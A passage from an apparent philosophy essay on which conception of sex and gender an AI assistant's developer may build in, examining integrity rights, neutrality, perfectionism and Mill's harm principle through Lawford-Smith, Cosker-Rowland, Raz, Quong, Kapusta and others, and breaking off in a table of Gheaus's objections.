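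Privacy explains why exposing someone as trans is wrong, but not why it is worse than making someone reveal their city of birth. It also cannot support a right to an X marker, because the marker reveals that its holder is non-binary. Autonomy, commonly understood as acting on motives one endorses, justifies too many rights. Someone may strongly want their hobbies printed on their driving licence, but the state does not wrong them by refusing.

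Integrity might also justify too many rights. Whittaker (2022), in *The Limits of Identity*, argues that the usual reasons for fully accepting trans people's identities would also require us to accept people who identify as another race, as non-human, or as disabled without an impairment. Whittaker thinks this counts against full acceptance. A similar worry applies to integrity, because a person could sincerely judge that she can live authentically only as a member of another race.

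Cosker-Rowland does not discuss that case, but the paper's treatment of religious objectors suggests a reply. A pharmacist who refuses to sell the morning-after pill, or a baker who refuses to make a cake for a gay wedding, may have a pro tanto integrity right that is outweighed by the harm to customers. This reply keeps the theory consistent, but it makes integrity rights common, so what people are owed depends mostly on how those rights are weighed. Gender-critical feminists can then claim integrity rights too, since many of them would feel ashamed to act against their convictions about sex.

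### Equality claims and belief claims

Lawford-Smith starts from a distinction between equality claims and belief claims, which the legal scholar Gary Francione drew in *The Transgender-Rights Issue* (The Philosophers' Magazine). An equality claim is a claim not to be discriminated against in goods such as jobs, housing and education. A belief claim is a claim to have others accept one's beliefs, or at least act as if they did.

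Francione illustrates both with a Catholic called John and a trans woman called Jane. John has a valid equality claim if an employer rejects him because he is Catholic, and so does Jane if an employer rejects her because she is trans. John also believes that a priest turns bread and wine into the body and blood of Christ. His colleagues do not discriminate against him by disbelieving this or declining to act as if it were true. Francione concludes that Jane's colleagues likewise need not believe that she is a woman, use her pronouns or admit her to the women's toilets, though some choose to use her pronouns to be friendly.

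*Limits of Defining Identity in Religion-Gender Conflicts* cautions that calling gender identity a belief system does not weaken trans people's interest in protection from discrimination, since defenders of religious exemptions think that beliefs justify more protection. Francione accepts the equality claims, so the caution applies mainly to anyone who uses his comparison to dismiss them.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that John's colleagues can work beside him for years without mentioning the Mass, but it is hard to talk about Jane without choosing a pronoun. Speakers can repeat her name instead, though people may notice. The title "Father" is a closer parallel. Many atheists use it for a priest without believing that ordination changed him. So using a word for someone need not express a belief about them, though this does not show that anyone may be compelled to use it.

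Whittaker similarly separates full acceptance of a trans woman's identity into believing that she is a woman, believing that she is sincere, using feminine pronouns where appropriate, supporting policies that affirm her identity, and encouraging others to do the same. People can do some of these without the others. Francione's phrase about acting "as if" a belief were true covers both using a pronoun in an email and allowing access to a changing room, which affect other people very differently.

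The distinction also blurs where the law allows employers to hire by sex. As Lawford-Smith notes, an agency that refuses to send a trans woman to a disabled client who has asked for a female carer may be discriminating against a trans person, or lawfully selecting by sex. Nobody can tell which without first deciding what "female" means in that law.

### Toleration, exemptions and accommodation

Lawford-Smith asks whether including trans people fully in public life requires the state and fellow citizens to treat them as the sex they identify with. She considers three ways liberal states have included other minorities.

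Toleration is the least demanding account. Lawford-Smith says that if a friend moves to the outback to live alone, nobody may stop her, but nobody has to bring her snacks. Toleration cannot require people to accept minorities' beliefs, because those beliefs conflict with one another. If a man's trans colleague says that gender identity makes someone a woman, and his gender-critical colleague says that sex does, he cannot believe both.

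This argument works well against a general duty to believe, but less well against a duty about self-description. The man could call his trans colleague "she" and avoid calling his gender-critical colleague "cisgender", a term for non-trans people that she may reject. A conflict arises only when one colleague's claim extends to how he describes the other. Lawford-Smith herself sees reasons to want more than toleration. Bettcher has argued that rejecting a trans person's account of herself may imply that she is lying or deluded, and Valentini thinks that repeated misjudgement of a minority can erode its members' self-respect.

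A stronger form of inclusion is exemption from rules that bind everyone else. Lawford-Smith thinks Laborde's exemptions for associations do not help much here, because trans groups seldom want permission to discriminate. In her view, they want others to count as discriminating unless those others accept certain beliefs, and a state that agreed would resemble one that adopted a religion. She argues that Australia breached neutrality by adding gender identity to its sex discrimination law, because comparing people with "the same" or "a different" gender identity presupposes that everyone has one. The complaint has some force against that wording, but a legislature can protect trans people without it, as Britain's does under the heading of gender reassignment.

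Lawford-Smith accepts that Laborde's exemptions for individuals may well apply to some trans people, because living as a woman is more than a preference for them and some would feel shame if they gave it up. She also accepts that if being treated as a woman is a matter of integrity for a trans woman, so is using women's spaces. But she thinks the claim differs from the Sikh builder's in three ways. Men who are not trans may also seek to be treated as women, for instance to get a place in a women's prison. Women bear some of the burden, in lost safety, privacy and fairness. And other groups have integrity interests that conflict with the claim. Her examples are feminists committed to female-only spaces, lesbians and gay men who want to affirm exclusively same-sex attraction, and believers whose religion teaches that the sexes are complementary.

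She calls the result an "integrity-interests standoff" and objects that Cosker-Rowland weighed only physical harm and ignored other people's integrity. She concedes that the case for exempting trans men from treatment as female "may well succeed". She also accepts that a standoff is unlikely in a student club or political party whose members already share trans-inclusive beliefs, and that where a standoff does exist and no more basic values are at stake, one group's greater disadvantage might decide it.

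The most demanding form of inclusion is full accommodation, which changes society to suit a group. Examples include wheelchair ramps and public toilets for women, who could not travel far from home without them. Lawford-Smith distinguishes accommodating a difference, as a ramp does, from ending a false separation between people who are the same, as racial desegregation did. She treats trans inclusion as a matter of difference, so she favours new provision such as all-gender toilets, open sporting categories and trans wings in men's prisons. On the identity-based conception of womanhood, trans women and other women are alike in the relevant respect, so separating them is a mistake. Whether to build new facilities or open existing ones therefore depends partly on the dispute about womanhood that neutrality was meant to avoid.

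Lawford-Smith's most important concession is that same-sex attraction may be a better comparison than Catholicism. Much of gay people's disadvantage came from other people's belief that homosexuality was immoral or unnatural, and societies changed their concept of marriage to include gay couples. If trans people's disadvantage has a similar source, fellow citizens have a stronger reason to revise their concept of a woman. Lawford-Smith replies that other people's disbelief probably does not cause that disadvantage. This is an empirical claim that depends partly on evidence about distress and suicide. She adds that feminists fought for women's spaces and developed the concept of gender to free women, so these were not simply arrangements a majority made for itself.

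In a footnote she considers whether the charge of partiality also applies to her own view. If the state should not adopt trans activists' beliefs, perhaps it should not adopt feminist beliefs either, such as those reflected in laws on sex-separated spaces. She answers that there are other reasons for these spaces, including women's safety, privacy and participation in public life. But she admits that some spaces feminists value might then have to be private, or might have no place in a liberal state.

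### Whether a description burdens the person described

The two accounts conflict less over documents than their conclusions suggest. Lawford-Smith opposes legal recognition if it brings, or people think it brings, a right to enter the other sex's spaces, and the right Cosker-Rowland defends does not bring one. A country that printed no gender markers and let refuges decide whom to admit would satisfy Cosker-Rowland's argument and avoid most of Lawford-Smith's objections. The standoff over integrity also matters little for documents, because the marker on a stranger's passport does not stop a feminist with a strong commitment to changing only among females from living by it.

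The disagreement is about whether people who describe a trans person as their birth sex burden that person's integrity or only withhold agreement. Laborde defines integrity as a fit between a person's commitments and her own actions. A passport can disturb that fit because Alexa has to hand it over herself. A colleague who calls Alexa "he" is acting on his own view, and she has not said anything she believes to be false. On this reading he only withholds agreement, as John's colleagues do when John tells them about the Mass.

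Cosker-Rowland could answer that, for many trans women, living as a woman includes being treated as one. Some ways of life do depend on other people. Nobody can live as a teacher without pupils, and Alexa could hardly live as a woman if every shop, employer and neighbour treated her as a man. But needing other people's cooperation does not give someone a right to it. A would-be teacher may not force people to be pupils, and Cosker-Rowland accepts that integrity rights do not normally entitle people to the means of living as they think they should.

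The Malaysian comparison suggests where to draw the line. Suppose the state deletes "Muslim" from a woman's identity card, but her aunt still calls her a Muslim. The aunt may hurt her, but she has not violated a basic liberty. It would be different if an employer made the woman wear a badge saying "Muslim", or if a hospital put the word on records that every other office relied on. Other people's descriptions of someone therefore burden her integrity when she has to present herself under them, or when an institution applies them so widely that she cannot escape them. In other cases, the speaker is withholding agreement, which may still be unkind and, in a workplace, may amount to harassment.

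This supports Lawford-Smith on individuals' speech and Cosker-Rowland on official records. It will not satisfy a trans person who experiences each "he" as a denial of who she is, or someone who thinks an official record should state sex because it is true. But the first needs a further argument about harm, and the second needs one about the purpose of the record.

### From citizens to users

Both authors write about states and citizens, and neither has applied their arguments to AI assistants. For an assistant, integrity rights bear on the developer mainly when an employer or public office imposes the assistant on people. Lawford-Smith's concern about compelled participation is also weaker, because no colleague has to say "she" when a program writes it.

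A developer might claim an integrity interest of its own. Laborde's conditions could support that claim if the developer is a church or a campaigning organisation that runs an assistant for its members. But Lawford-Smith argues that most universities and businesses cannot claim an integrity interest in their trans-inclusion policies, because those policies lie outside their main purpose. The same applies to a company that sells a general-purpose assistant, whichever definition of "woman" it prefers, though the company may still have ordinary freedom of speech.

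An English-language assistant rarely needs to describe the user's gender, because "you" has no gender. It may need to when it chooses a title or writes in the user's voice, and more often in a language such as Spanish, where many adjectives show the speaker's gender. If Alexa asks for a cover letter and the draft describes her as a man, she must correct it before presenting it as her own. This is the closest parallel to the passport, though the burden is much lighter because she can edit the text. Integrity is a reason to use her own description. It is also a reason not to begin a gender-critical user's short biography with "cisgender woman". When a user has said nothing about gender, the assistant can leave it out, following the example of decertification.

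Describing a third party involves at least two people's interests. The email about Sam, the colleague who has come out as a trans woman, will go out under the user's name. If the assistant silently changes the user's "he" to "she", or "she" to "he", it makes the user present a view that may not be theirs. Integrity gives the assistant a reason to leave the wording alone or raise the choice openly.

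Sam's own integrity counts for more if the text becomes a record that others will rely on, such as a personnel file. An assistant that volunteers Sam's birth sex from an old document could also expose Sam as trans, as a contradictory driving licence can. That information may be necessary in a medical summary, but it isn't in a meeting invitation. If the assistant is only discussing Sam with the user in private, the integrity arguments don't determine which pronoun to use, so the developer needs other grounds for a default.

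General assertions such as "a woman is anyone who identifies as one" are least like the passport case. Cosker-Rowland explicitly does not argue that the state should adopt that definition, so a developer cannot use the integrity argument to justify the identity-based rule. A public agency that adopted the rule would face Lawford-Smith's charge of breaching neutrality. But Lawford-Smith lists the definition of a woman as an "adult human female" among the gender-critical colleague's belief claims in her example of two colleagues with conflicting beliefs, so her charge applies to the sex-based rule too. Francione would resist this because he thinks Jane's claim to be a woman is false. He may be right, but he would have to settle the philosophical dispute before applying neutrality, which would defeat the purpose of neutrality.

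## What perfectionist ethics allows a developer to build in

Perfectionists let institutions promote objectively better ways of living even when people disagree about which those are. A developer who shares this view can ask which default stance on gender would help its users live well, without having to find neutral ground between the sex-based and identity-based conceptions.

Perfectionists call some activities, relationships and states of affairs objectively good, meaning good in themselves and not because anybody desires or enjoys them (Steven Wall, *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007). Some perfectionists derive these goods from human nature, for example from the capacity to reason. Others defend a list of goods, such as friendship and knowledge, without deriving them from human nature. Perfectionists need not believe in a single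 best life, since a scholar and an athlete may both live excellent lives that nobody can rank.

Perfectionist ethics extends to companies more easily than public reason does, because under it everyone, not just officials, should care how well other people's lives go. Wall (2017), in *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, cites Chan's distinction between state-centred and multicentred perfectionism. If bodies outside government can promote the good too, a developer might claim to be one of them.

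### Raz and Wall on promoting the good

Joseph Raz made the best-known modern case against neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought valuable ways of life often need political support, so strict neutrality would put them at risk. He remained a liberal because he thought autonomy was central to a good life under modern conditions. By autonomy he meant being at least part author of one's own life. In *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, an interview with Marshall, Quong says Raz thinks an autonomous person needs the mental abilities to understand her choices, enough varied options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

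Raz added that autonomy has value only when people use it to pursue worthwhile options. A government that makes a worthless option more expensive may therefore take away nothing of value, provided enough good options remain. Robert George, a conservative natural-law philosopher, discusses this condition in *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (1991). People who accept the condition can still disagree completely about which options are worthwhile.

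In his later defence, Wall distinguishes two ways of promoting the good without coercion. A state can help people make their own decisions, for instance by teaching them to judge evidence, or it can steer them towards particular pursuits, for instance by subsidising opera. Wall also proposes a limited kind of neutrality. If members of a society hold several ideals that cannot be rationally ranked, the state should be even-handed in any support it gives them, but this requirement does not protect an ideal that is worse than its rivals.

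### A default stance as non-coercive promotion

Governments promote the good coercively when they threaten to punish people for living badly, and non-coercively through education, subsidies and public endorsement. An assistant's default stance is most like endorsement, because a user who reads that a woman is anyone who identifies as one can ignore the sentence or argue with it. The stance comes closer to compulsory education when a school requires pupils to use the assistant.

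State support for the good usually depends on taxes, which people must pay whether or not they approve. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* defends such support but accepts that it relies on indirect coercion. A developer that builds a stance into its own product does not tax anyone, so in this respect its position is stronger than a government's.

Non-coercive influence can still be manipulative. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that when a state deliberately changes the costs of people's options, it treats them as unable to decide on the merits. A default stance doesn't change any costs, but it can influence a user without her noticing. For example, a pronoun in a draft email gives her no argument to assess.

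George Sher, another defender of perfectionism, replies that every government shapes people's preferences, if only by accident, and that doing so on purpose doesn't in itself reduce their autonomy further. Developers can say something similar, because a model will acquire some default from its training text whatever they do. But some kinds of influence may still be worse than others. Ronald Dworkin, who rejected perfectionism, wanted people's ethical surroundings to result from the free choices of millions of people. A default inherited from training text comes closer to that ideal than one chosen by a policy team, although the text over-represents some groups and paid raters then alter the result.

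Perfectionists have their own standard for acceptable influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one understanding of respect on which a state may support a disputed ideal if the ideal is sound and the state offers citizens valid reasons for it, since this engages their ability to think. An assistant could meet the second condition by saying that it defines a woman as an adult human female and explaining why, but not by showing that view only through its choice of pronouns.

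### Three rival accounts of the good

A perfectionist developer would need to name the good it wants to promote, show that it is a real good and not just something people want, show that the proposed stance promotes it, and check that any loss of autonomy for users is acceptable. Suppose a user writes, "I'm a woman, but I've never liked the things women are supposed to like. What does that say about me?" Three developers with different accounts of the good might build in the following stances.

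| Good to promote | What the assistant tells her | Rule it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity of the sexes | Her tastes don't make her any less a woman; being female is a fact about her body that gives marriage and motherhood part of their meaning | Sex-based |
| Authenticity | Only she can say; some people with her experience identify as men or as non-binary, and many are content to be women | Identity-based |
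| A society without gender roles | Her tastes say nothing about her, but the expectations say something about her society | Sex-based |

Natural-law philosophers such as John Finnis and Robert George hold that certain basic goods, including knowledge, friendship and marriage, make any human life better. They understand marriage as the union of a man and a woman, whose bodies complement each other in reproduction. On this view, a person's sex is part of who she is, and accepting it is good for her.

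It is difficult to show that complementarity is a good for everyone. Human sexual reproduction does not by itself show that each person lives better by accepting her sex. Finnis does not try to deduce the basic goods from facts about human nature, so he has to explain why his list includes marriage but not self-definition. Both men also belong to the Catholic tradition, which honours celibate priests and nuns, so a life can be excellent without marriage. Defenders can answer that celibates give up marriage for something higher and still affirm its value.

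The ideal of authenticity, or self-definition, is that people should shape their lives to fit their own understanding of themselves. Mill's praise of individuality is one source. The ideal also appears in Cosker-Rowland's observation that many trans people think an authentic life requires them to live as the gender they identify with. A defender has to show that authenticity is good in itself, not only that many people want it. Raz's condition raises a further problem. A person can be authentically cruel, so authenticity needs other goods to direct it.

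Authenticity also supports the identity-based rule less firmly than it first seems to. An assistant would override a gender-critical woman's self-definition by telling her she had a gender identity, just as it would override a trans man's by telling him he was a woman. Like an integrity right, authenticity favours using each person's own description over applying one definition to everyone.

Lawford-Smith, in *Ending sex-based oppression*, defends the ideal of a society without gender norms, by which she means social expectations about behaviour that people apply to others because of their sex. She pictures gender as two cages, one for each sex, and compares four ways of improving them:

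- People could move freely from one cage to the other, which she calls the transgender pathway.
- They could add new cages, the third-gender pathway.
- They could leave through escape hatches, the nonbinary pathway.
- They could enlarge both cages until they covered the same ground and confined nobody, the gender abolition pathway.

She thinks each would be better than the present but prefers abolition because it would free the most people. On that path, women break the norms of femininity without ceasing to call themselves women. She allows that some differences in interests might remain, such as those related to reproduction.

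Lawford-Smith accepts that gender abolition has drawbacks. People whose distress is about their bodies would probably still want to leave their sex class once the norms were gone. Some trans people want to live by the norms of the other sex and would lose the chance. She quotes the trans writer Andrea Long Chu, who is "not at all interested in dismantling gender".

The natural-law developer and the feminist developer would therefore build in the same definition to promote opposing ideals. A feminist who shares Lawford-Smith's ideal could instead choose Haslanger's conception, on which "woman" names a subordinate social position that a just society would abolish, so a developer that has settled which good to promote may still have to choose a definition.

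All three developers would also need evidence that hearing a definition from an assistant improves anyone's life. Kymlicka argues that a person's life does not go better when she leads it by values she does not endorse. On a weaker version of this claim, an activity can improve her life as long as she is not alienated from it, so a tax break might do some good by drawing people with no opinion about art into museums. Even then, a default stance could benefit only users without a firm view. A trans man who reads that he is a woman, or a gender-critical feminist who reads that she has a gender identity, will gain nothing from it.

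Perfectionism thus permits a developer to build in a conception of sex and gender but does not determine which one. The developer must first decide what a good life is, which is at least as hard as deciding what a woman is. Wall's limited neutrality would help if reason could not rank the three ideals, but George and Lawford-Smith each think their own ideal is better. Perfectionists also agree that people in power may hold false beliefs about the good, and a technology company has no special expertise on the subject.

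### The charges of paternalism and disrespect

Quong mainly objects that perfectionism is paternalistic even without coercion. On his account, you act paternalistically when you try to benefit someone partly because you doubt her ability to decide well for herself. He thinks this is presumptively wrong towards competent adults, though not young children, and that strong enough reasons can justify it. He asks why a state should subsidise good pursuits if its citizens already have their fair share of rights and resources. A developer can similarly expect to be asked why an assistant should choose a conception of womanhood for users who already have accurate information and fair accounts of the arguments.

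Quong also presents Raz with a dilemma. Suppose a government could hypnotise people so that they never even considered bad options, such as watching Michael Bay's films. Their good options would stay open, so Raz's reason for opposing imprisonment would not apply. Raz could object that hypnosis is manipulative, but Quong replies that many subsidies are too, so consistency would require Raz to give up much of his perfectionism. Like the hypnosis, a hidden default stance can make some thoughts less likely to occur to a user without giving her a reason to reject them.

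Perfectionists have several replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a state enforcing a disputed view of justice also presumes that some citizens are mistaken, yet nobody concludes that it treats them as children. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, argues that Quong's account places impossible demands on people, given that we have a duty to reduce wrongdoing. A developer's motive may also not be paternalistic, since it might build in "adult human female" simply because it thinks the definition is true, as a dictionary editor might. These replies work well for a stance that the assistant states and defends openly, but they do little to justify one that influences users without their noticing.

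The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes a different objection, that perfectionism is disrespectful. In Nussbaum (2017), *Liberalismo Perfeccionista y Liberalismo Político (Parte II)*, a Spanish translation of a 2011 article, she says political liberals owe respect to persons, not to their doctrines. But she thinks people's doctrines are so deeply part of their search for meaning that if a government publicly disparages those doctrines, it implies that the people who hold them are worth less than other citizens.

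Perfectionists answer that people can revise their beliefs, so a state can respect their capacity to reason while disagreeing with their conclusions. They add that many beliefs about the good are peripheral to a person's sense of who she is, but this second point helps little with gender. Many trans people's understanding of themselves is central to who they are, as are many religious believers' views of the sexes and many feminists' convictions about womanhood. Any conception of gender that a developer built in would therefore contradict beliefs central to who some users are, which a subsidy for opera seldom does. However, Nussbaum was writing about governments, and a company's opinion doesn't imply the same thing about who counts as an equal citizen.

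Nussbaum's argument also depends on which doctrines deserve respect. In *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect* (2014), Wall credits her with exposing an ambiguity in the word "reasonable". It can mean only that people treat others fairly, or also that they form their beliefs well. Nussbaum prefers the weaker standard, which counts even astrology as reasonable. Perfectionists reply that if persons deserve respect because they can reason, a doctrine that ignores the evidence has a weaker claim to respect. A higher standard would not decide the gender dispute, though, because philosophers on each side respond to evidence and argument.

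Some perfectionists reply that neutrality also rests on a view of the good. Wall says that its defenders overvalue goods connected with agreement and undervalue others. A developer that adopted the report-the-dispute rule for the sake of social peace would have ranked peace above stating what it believes to be true. Quong told Marshall that his liberalism starts from moral ideas, such as the equality of citizens, but that these concern justice. People who accept those ideas share a standard for settling their disagreements about justice, whereas people who disagree about the good life may share no standard at all. The dispute about womanhood sometimes lacks a shared standard too, since Byrne and Dembroff disagree even about what counts as evidence.

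Quong's answer shows that neutrality need not rest on a complete picture of the good life, but not that every claim about the good is too controversial to act on. In *Public reason and perfectionism*, Lister argues that public justification leaves room for perfectionism if there are claims about the good that no one can reasonably reject.

### Understanding and independent judgement as the goods

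A developer could aim to improve users' understanding of the dispute over gender and their ability to judge it for themselves, without first choosing among complementarity, authenticity and abolition. Supporters of all three have reason to value understanding. Finnis counts knowledge as a basic good, a person who wants to define herself needs to know the alternatives, and a feminist who wants to end gender norms needs people to recognise them as norms. As Spinoza observed, one person's understanding also takes nothing away from anyone else's. This aim interferes little with autonomy, because understanding one's choices is part of what Raz means by autonomy.

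It is debatable whether this still counts as perfectionism. Colburn, who writes about autonomy as a foundation for liberalism, notes that Rawls often took his own view to rule out state promotion of autonomy. On that view, a state that promotes independent judgement is promoting a controversial ideal. But Colburn also distinguishes values with specific content from content-neutral ones. Wall, in *Autonomy and options*, calls the value of autonomy "adverbial", meaning that people realise it through how they pursue other goods. A Catholic mother, a trans woman and a radical feminist could each judge independently and still live quite differently.

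Designing an assistant to encourage independent judgement is still perfectionism, though a thin kind, because the developer treats such judgement as good even for users who do not want it. Someone who would rather trust her church or community on what a woman is may find repeated invitations to reflect tiresome or damaging. The developer should therefore make the arguments available and let her decide whether to pursue them.

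A stronger objection is that understanding requires truth. A gender-critical feminist can say that an assistant that promotes understanding should simply define a woman as "an adult human female", while a trans-inclusive philosopher can say it should affirm that trans women are women.

A user who accepts a true statement from an assistant gains a true belief but may not understand why it is true. When informed people still disagree after hearing one another's arguments, she most needs those arguments. The rule that the assistant should report the dispute is therefore provisional. If one side's arguments came to persuade nearly everyone who studied them, the assistant should say so and give the answer. Officials bound by public reason might still have to leave the question open, because their rule depends on what reasonable citizens accept.

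An assistant that aims to promote understanding would also have to do more under the report-the-dispute rule than one that aims only to be fair. Listing three definitions would treat the parties equally but teach the user little. A better answer would explain what attracts people to each view, which biological facts all sides accept, and what the disagreement depends on, such as how much weight to give ordinary usage. This explanation would be out of place in a reply to someone who wants help with a birthday card.

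Under the sex-based or identity-based rule, the assistant hides from users that there is a question to judge. But a good teacher sometimes defends a thesis so that students will argue back, and an assistant with a declared viewpoint could do the same. If the good to be promoted is understanding, a developer may build in a stance that the assistant declares, gives reasons for and is willing to debate, but not one it leaves unstated.

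### AI research on flourishing and thick values

Some AI researchers now propose goals close to perfectionism. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, whose affiliations include Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want assistants to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They compare this with psychology's move from treating illness to studying what makes people thrive. They reject any single ideal of the good life and want users to set their own aims. They distinguish guidance that a user has authorised to help her keep to her own long-term goals from goals that somebody else defines for her.

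Laukkonen and colleagues do not mention gender when they discuss cultural disagreement and paternalism, but their proposals have fairly clear implications for it. They want communities to adapt models to their own values, so a church could run an assistant that teaches complementarity and a trans charity could run one that affirms self-definition. That leaves open what the general product should say to a user who has chosen neither. They concede that designers cannot avoid a normative choice when values are fundamentally opposed. In such cases they favour assistants that acknowledge uncertainty and invite reflection, which is close to treating understanding as the good. They also describe measuring whether an assistant builds the skills a user needs to manage without it. On gender, a developer could test whether a conversation makes users better at stating an opponent's argument in terms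 the opponent would accept.

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that record why people value something as well as what they prefer. In their example, a record of preferences shows that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, but omits the reasons the groups could debate. The method would also suit gender. A natural-law Catholic and a radical feminist may both want an assistant to define a woman as "an adult human female", and a company that trained its model on their ratings could not tell them apart. A thick model would record that the Catholic values the complementarity of the sexes and the feminist wants to abolish gender norms. It would not settle which of them was right, and Edelman and colleagues deliberately leave open which values people should endorse.

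Other work starts from a more definite account of the good. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) takes its standard from one religious tradition. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) scores answers against stated principles for each dimension of flourishing. It gives a weight of 3 to whether an answer refers to those principles, 4 to whether it agrees with at least half of them, and 5 to whether it agrees with at least 75% of them. Whether the answer encourages discussion or introspection has a weight of 1. A developer that trained its assistant to score well would reward agreement with an account of the good far more than independent judgement.

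Graders using the rubric also judge whether an answer embodies "love, truth, human dignity, and responsible stewardship". People on every side of the gender dispute claim truth and dignity for their own position, so the score for an answer to "What is a woman?" would depend on what the grader already believed.

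## What Mill's harm principle allows a developer to build in

A perfectionist developer acts on its own view of what makes a user's life better. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people may interfere with a competent adult's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good, physical or moral, is not reason enough. He had in mind both legal penalties and "the moral coercion of public opinion", so the principle applies to private companies as well as governments. He excluded children, who need protection from themselves as well as from other people.

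### What counts as harm

Mill does not count offence alone as harm. He imagines a mostly Muslim country that bans pork for everybody. The majority's disgust is sincere, but he thinks the public has no business interfering with what an individual eats. A trans man may likewise resent reading that a man is an adult human male, and a gender-critical woman may resent reading that a man is anyone who identifies as one, but neither reaction shows that the assistant has harmed anybody.

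Mill uses "harm" to mean definite damage, or a definite risk of damage, to people's interests, especially those that ought to count as rights. Even then, society should not always step in. Whoever wins a competitive examination harms the losers, and nobody thinks society should prevent it. When conduct hurts or neglects other people without violating their rights, Mill thinks others may criticise it but the law should not punish it. Many complaints about an assistant's language concern conduct of this kind.

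Mill gives speech extra protection. In his example, a journalist may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. By that standard, an assistant may help a user argue in an essay that trans women are men, or that gender-critical feminism is a form of prejudice, but it may not help write either message for a crowd gathered outside a named person's home.

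### Whose liberty is at stake

Three parties have different claims under the harm principle: the developer, who speaks through the assistant; the user, who asks and reads; and anyone the text describes who takes no part in the conversation.

A law that banned developers from building in either the sex-based or the identity-based rule would suppress an opinion, and Mill would oppose it even if only one person held that opinion. But a company that sells answers is also a trader, and Mill calls trade a social act because anyone who sells to the public affects other people's interests. He thought the law could require a chemist to label a poison as dangerous, since no buyer could wish not to know. A duty to disclose an assistant's default stance would similarly inform users while letting the developer keep the stance.

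The user should be free to ask, read and write what she likes. A default stance takes away little of this freedom, because she can disagree with it or ask for the other side. She loses more of it if the assistant refuses to draft her argument or silently rewrites her words.

Mill also feared social tyranny, which leaves people fewer ways to escape than the law does. He objected to a single system of state education because it would mould people to be alike, and he would accept state schools only as one experiment among many competing ones. A handful of assistants with the same default could have a similar effect without state involvement. The harm principle may therefore protect a developer's choice of the identity-based or sex-based rule, even though Mill's reasons for valuing liberty count against that choice's effect on opinion. His remedy would be criticism and a wider range of assistants,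 with prohibition only for definite harm.

### The case for free discussion

Mill takes it as settled that a government may not decide "what doctrines or what arguments" people are allowed to hear. He spends most of his chapter on discussion arguing that the public should not decide this either, even when it is nearly unanimous. His four reasons are all against silencing an opinion. A default stance silences nobody, so they apply to an assistant only to the extent that it withholds opposing views from its users.

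His first reason is that the silenced opinion may be true. People who suppress it assume that they are infallible, which for Mill means deciding a question for others without letting them hear the opposing case, not merely feeling certain. A developer can have its assistant define a woman as an adult human female without assuming infallibility if the assistant also explains Bettcher's view when a user asks. The developer does assume infallibility if it tells the assistant to dismiss that view as confused, as does the developer of an identity-based assistant that will not give Byrne's arguments.

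An opinion that is false overall may still contain part of the truth. The sex-based conception explains why people readily call Mitochondrial Eve a woman, and the identity-based conception explains how many trans communities use the word. An assistant required to use only one of these definitions would tend to leave out the considerations that definition handles badly. Mill claims only that nobody can know in advance which rejected views contain some truth, not that all of them do.

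The other two reasons apply even if the developer has the right answer. When a true opinion goes unchallenged, people come to hold it as a prejudice, with little idea of its grounds. Eventually they lose much of its meaning and repeat it as a formula. "Trans women are women" and "adult human female" are both short enough to become slogans, and a user who sees only one of them, hundreds of times, may never learn the arguments for it.

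These last two reasons also set a standard for the report-the-dispute rule. Mill says people must hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest, not only as their own teachers present them. An assistant that sums up each conception in a careful sentence doesn't meet that standard, but it can come closer by quoting each conception's defenders and arguing each case at full strength when a user wants it.

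Mill does not ask for balance on every subject. In mathematics, he says, all the argument is on one side, and he expects the number of undisputed truths to grow as knowledge improves. So an assistant need not invent a debate about which sex produces eggs. On disputed subjects, he comes close to stating the report-the-dispute rule. He wants state examinations on religion or politics to test only whether students know that certain writers or churches hold an opinion, and on what grounds. This restriction applies to the state's examinations, and he would let parents have their children taught a religion at the same schools, so his proposal supports the rule more strongly for a public agency's assistant than for a private one.

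### Whether misgendering is a harm

Kapusta (2016), in *Misgendering and Its Moral Contestability*, describes the damage that gendered words can do. She uses "misgendering" broadly to include both calling a trans woman "he" and defining "woman" in a way that excludes some trans women or treats them as marginal cases.

Kapusta distinguishes psychological, moral and political harms. Repeated small slights can contribute to anxiety, depression and poor health. Repeatedly being called a man can wear down a trans woman's self-respect and deny her a part in shaping how society understands gender. A legal definition that classes her as a man can expose her to abuse and make it harder to get services, work or housing. Kapusta cites research on slights against marginalised groups, but acknowledges that her argument assumes these harms.

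Kapusta's main example is Laura, an invented trans woman of about fifty-five whom most strangers take to be a man. A doctor testing Laura for prostate cancer calls her a man because she has a prostate, though he could discuss her prostate without using that word. Kapusta argues that his medical expertise does not entitle him to choose the word, because Laura is making an ethical objection to how he treats her, not disputing a fact about her body.

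Kapusta asks what would happen if people, governments and courts generally adopted a definition from a philosophy journal. She does not claim that publishing the definition harms Laura, who will probably never read it. If some trans women would suffer these harms once it was generally adopted, the definition is unacceptable from a transgender standpoint. A definition used by an assistant with hundreds of millions of users is much closer to general adoption than one in a journal, so her test applies directly to the sex-based rule. Adding polite pronouns would not make that rule acceptable, because Kapusta also rejects the view that Laura is really a man but that others should call her a woman for ethical reasons. On that view, she argues, the word becomes a "pitying concession".

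The test is explicitly relative to a standpoint, and people with other standpoints can use it too. A gender-critical feminist could apply it to the identity-based conception, which she thinks would leave females without a word for what they suffer because of their sex. If each definition fails the test from somebody's standpoint, the test gives no basis for choosing between them. Someone applying Mill's principle would still have to compare the size and likelihood of the two harms.

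In *Feminism without "gender identity"*, Gheaus accepts that misgendering wrongs trans people but denies that their gender identity explains why. She examines six accounts of what a gender identity could be.

| What gender identity might be | Gheaus's objection |
|---|---|
| Behaving in ways typical or untypical of one's sex | Someone who gets this wrong shows only ignorance of what is typical |
| Comfort or discomfort with one's sexed body | This can explain the harm, but it leaves out trans people who are content with their bodies |
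| The gender role in which one grew up | Most trans women did not grow up in the role of a girl |
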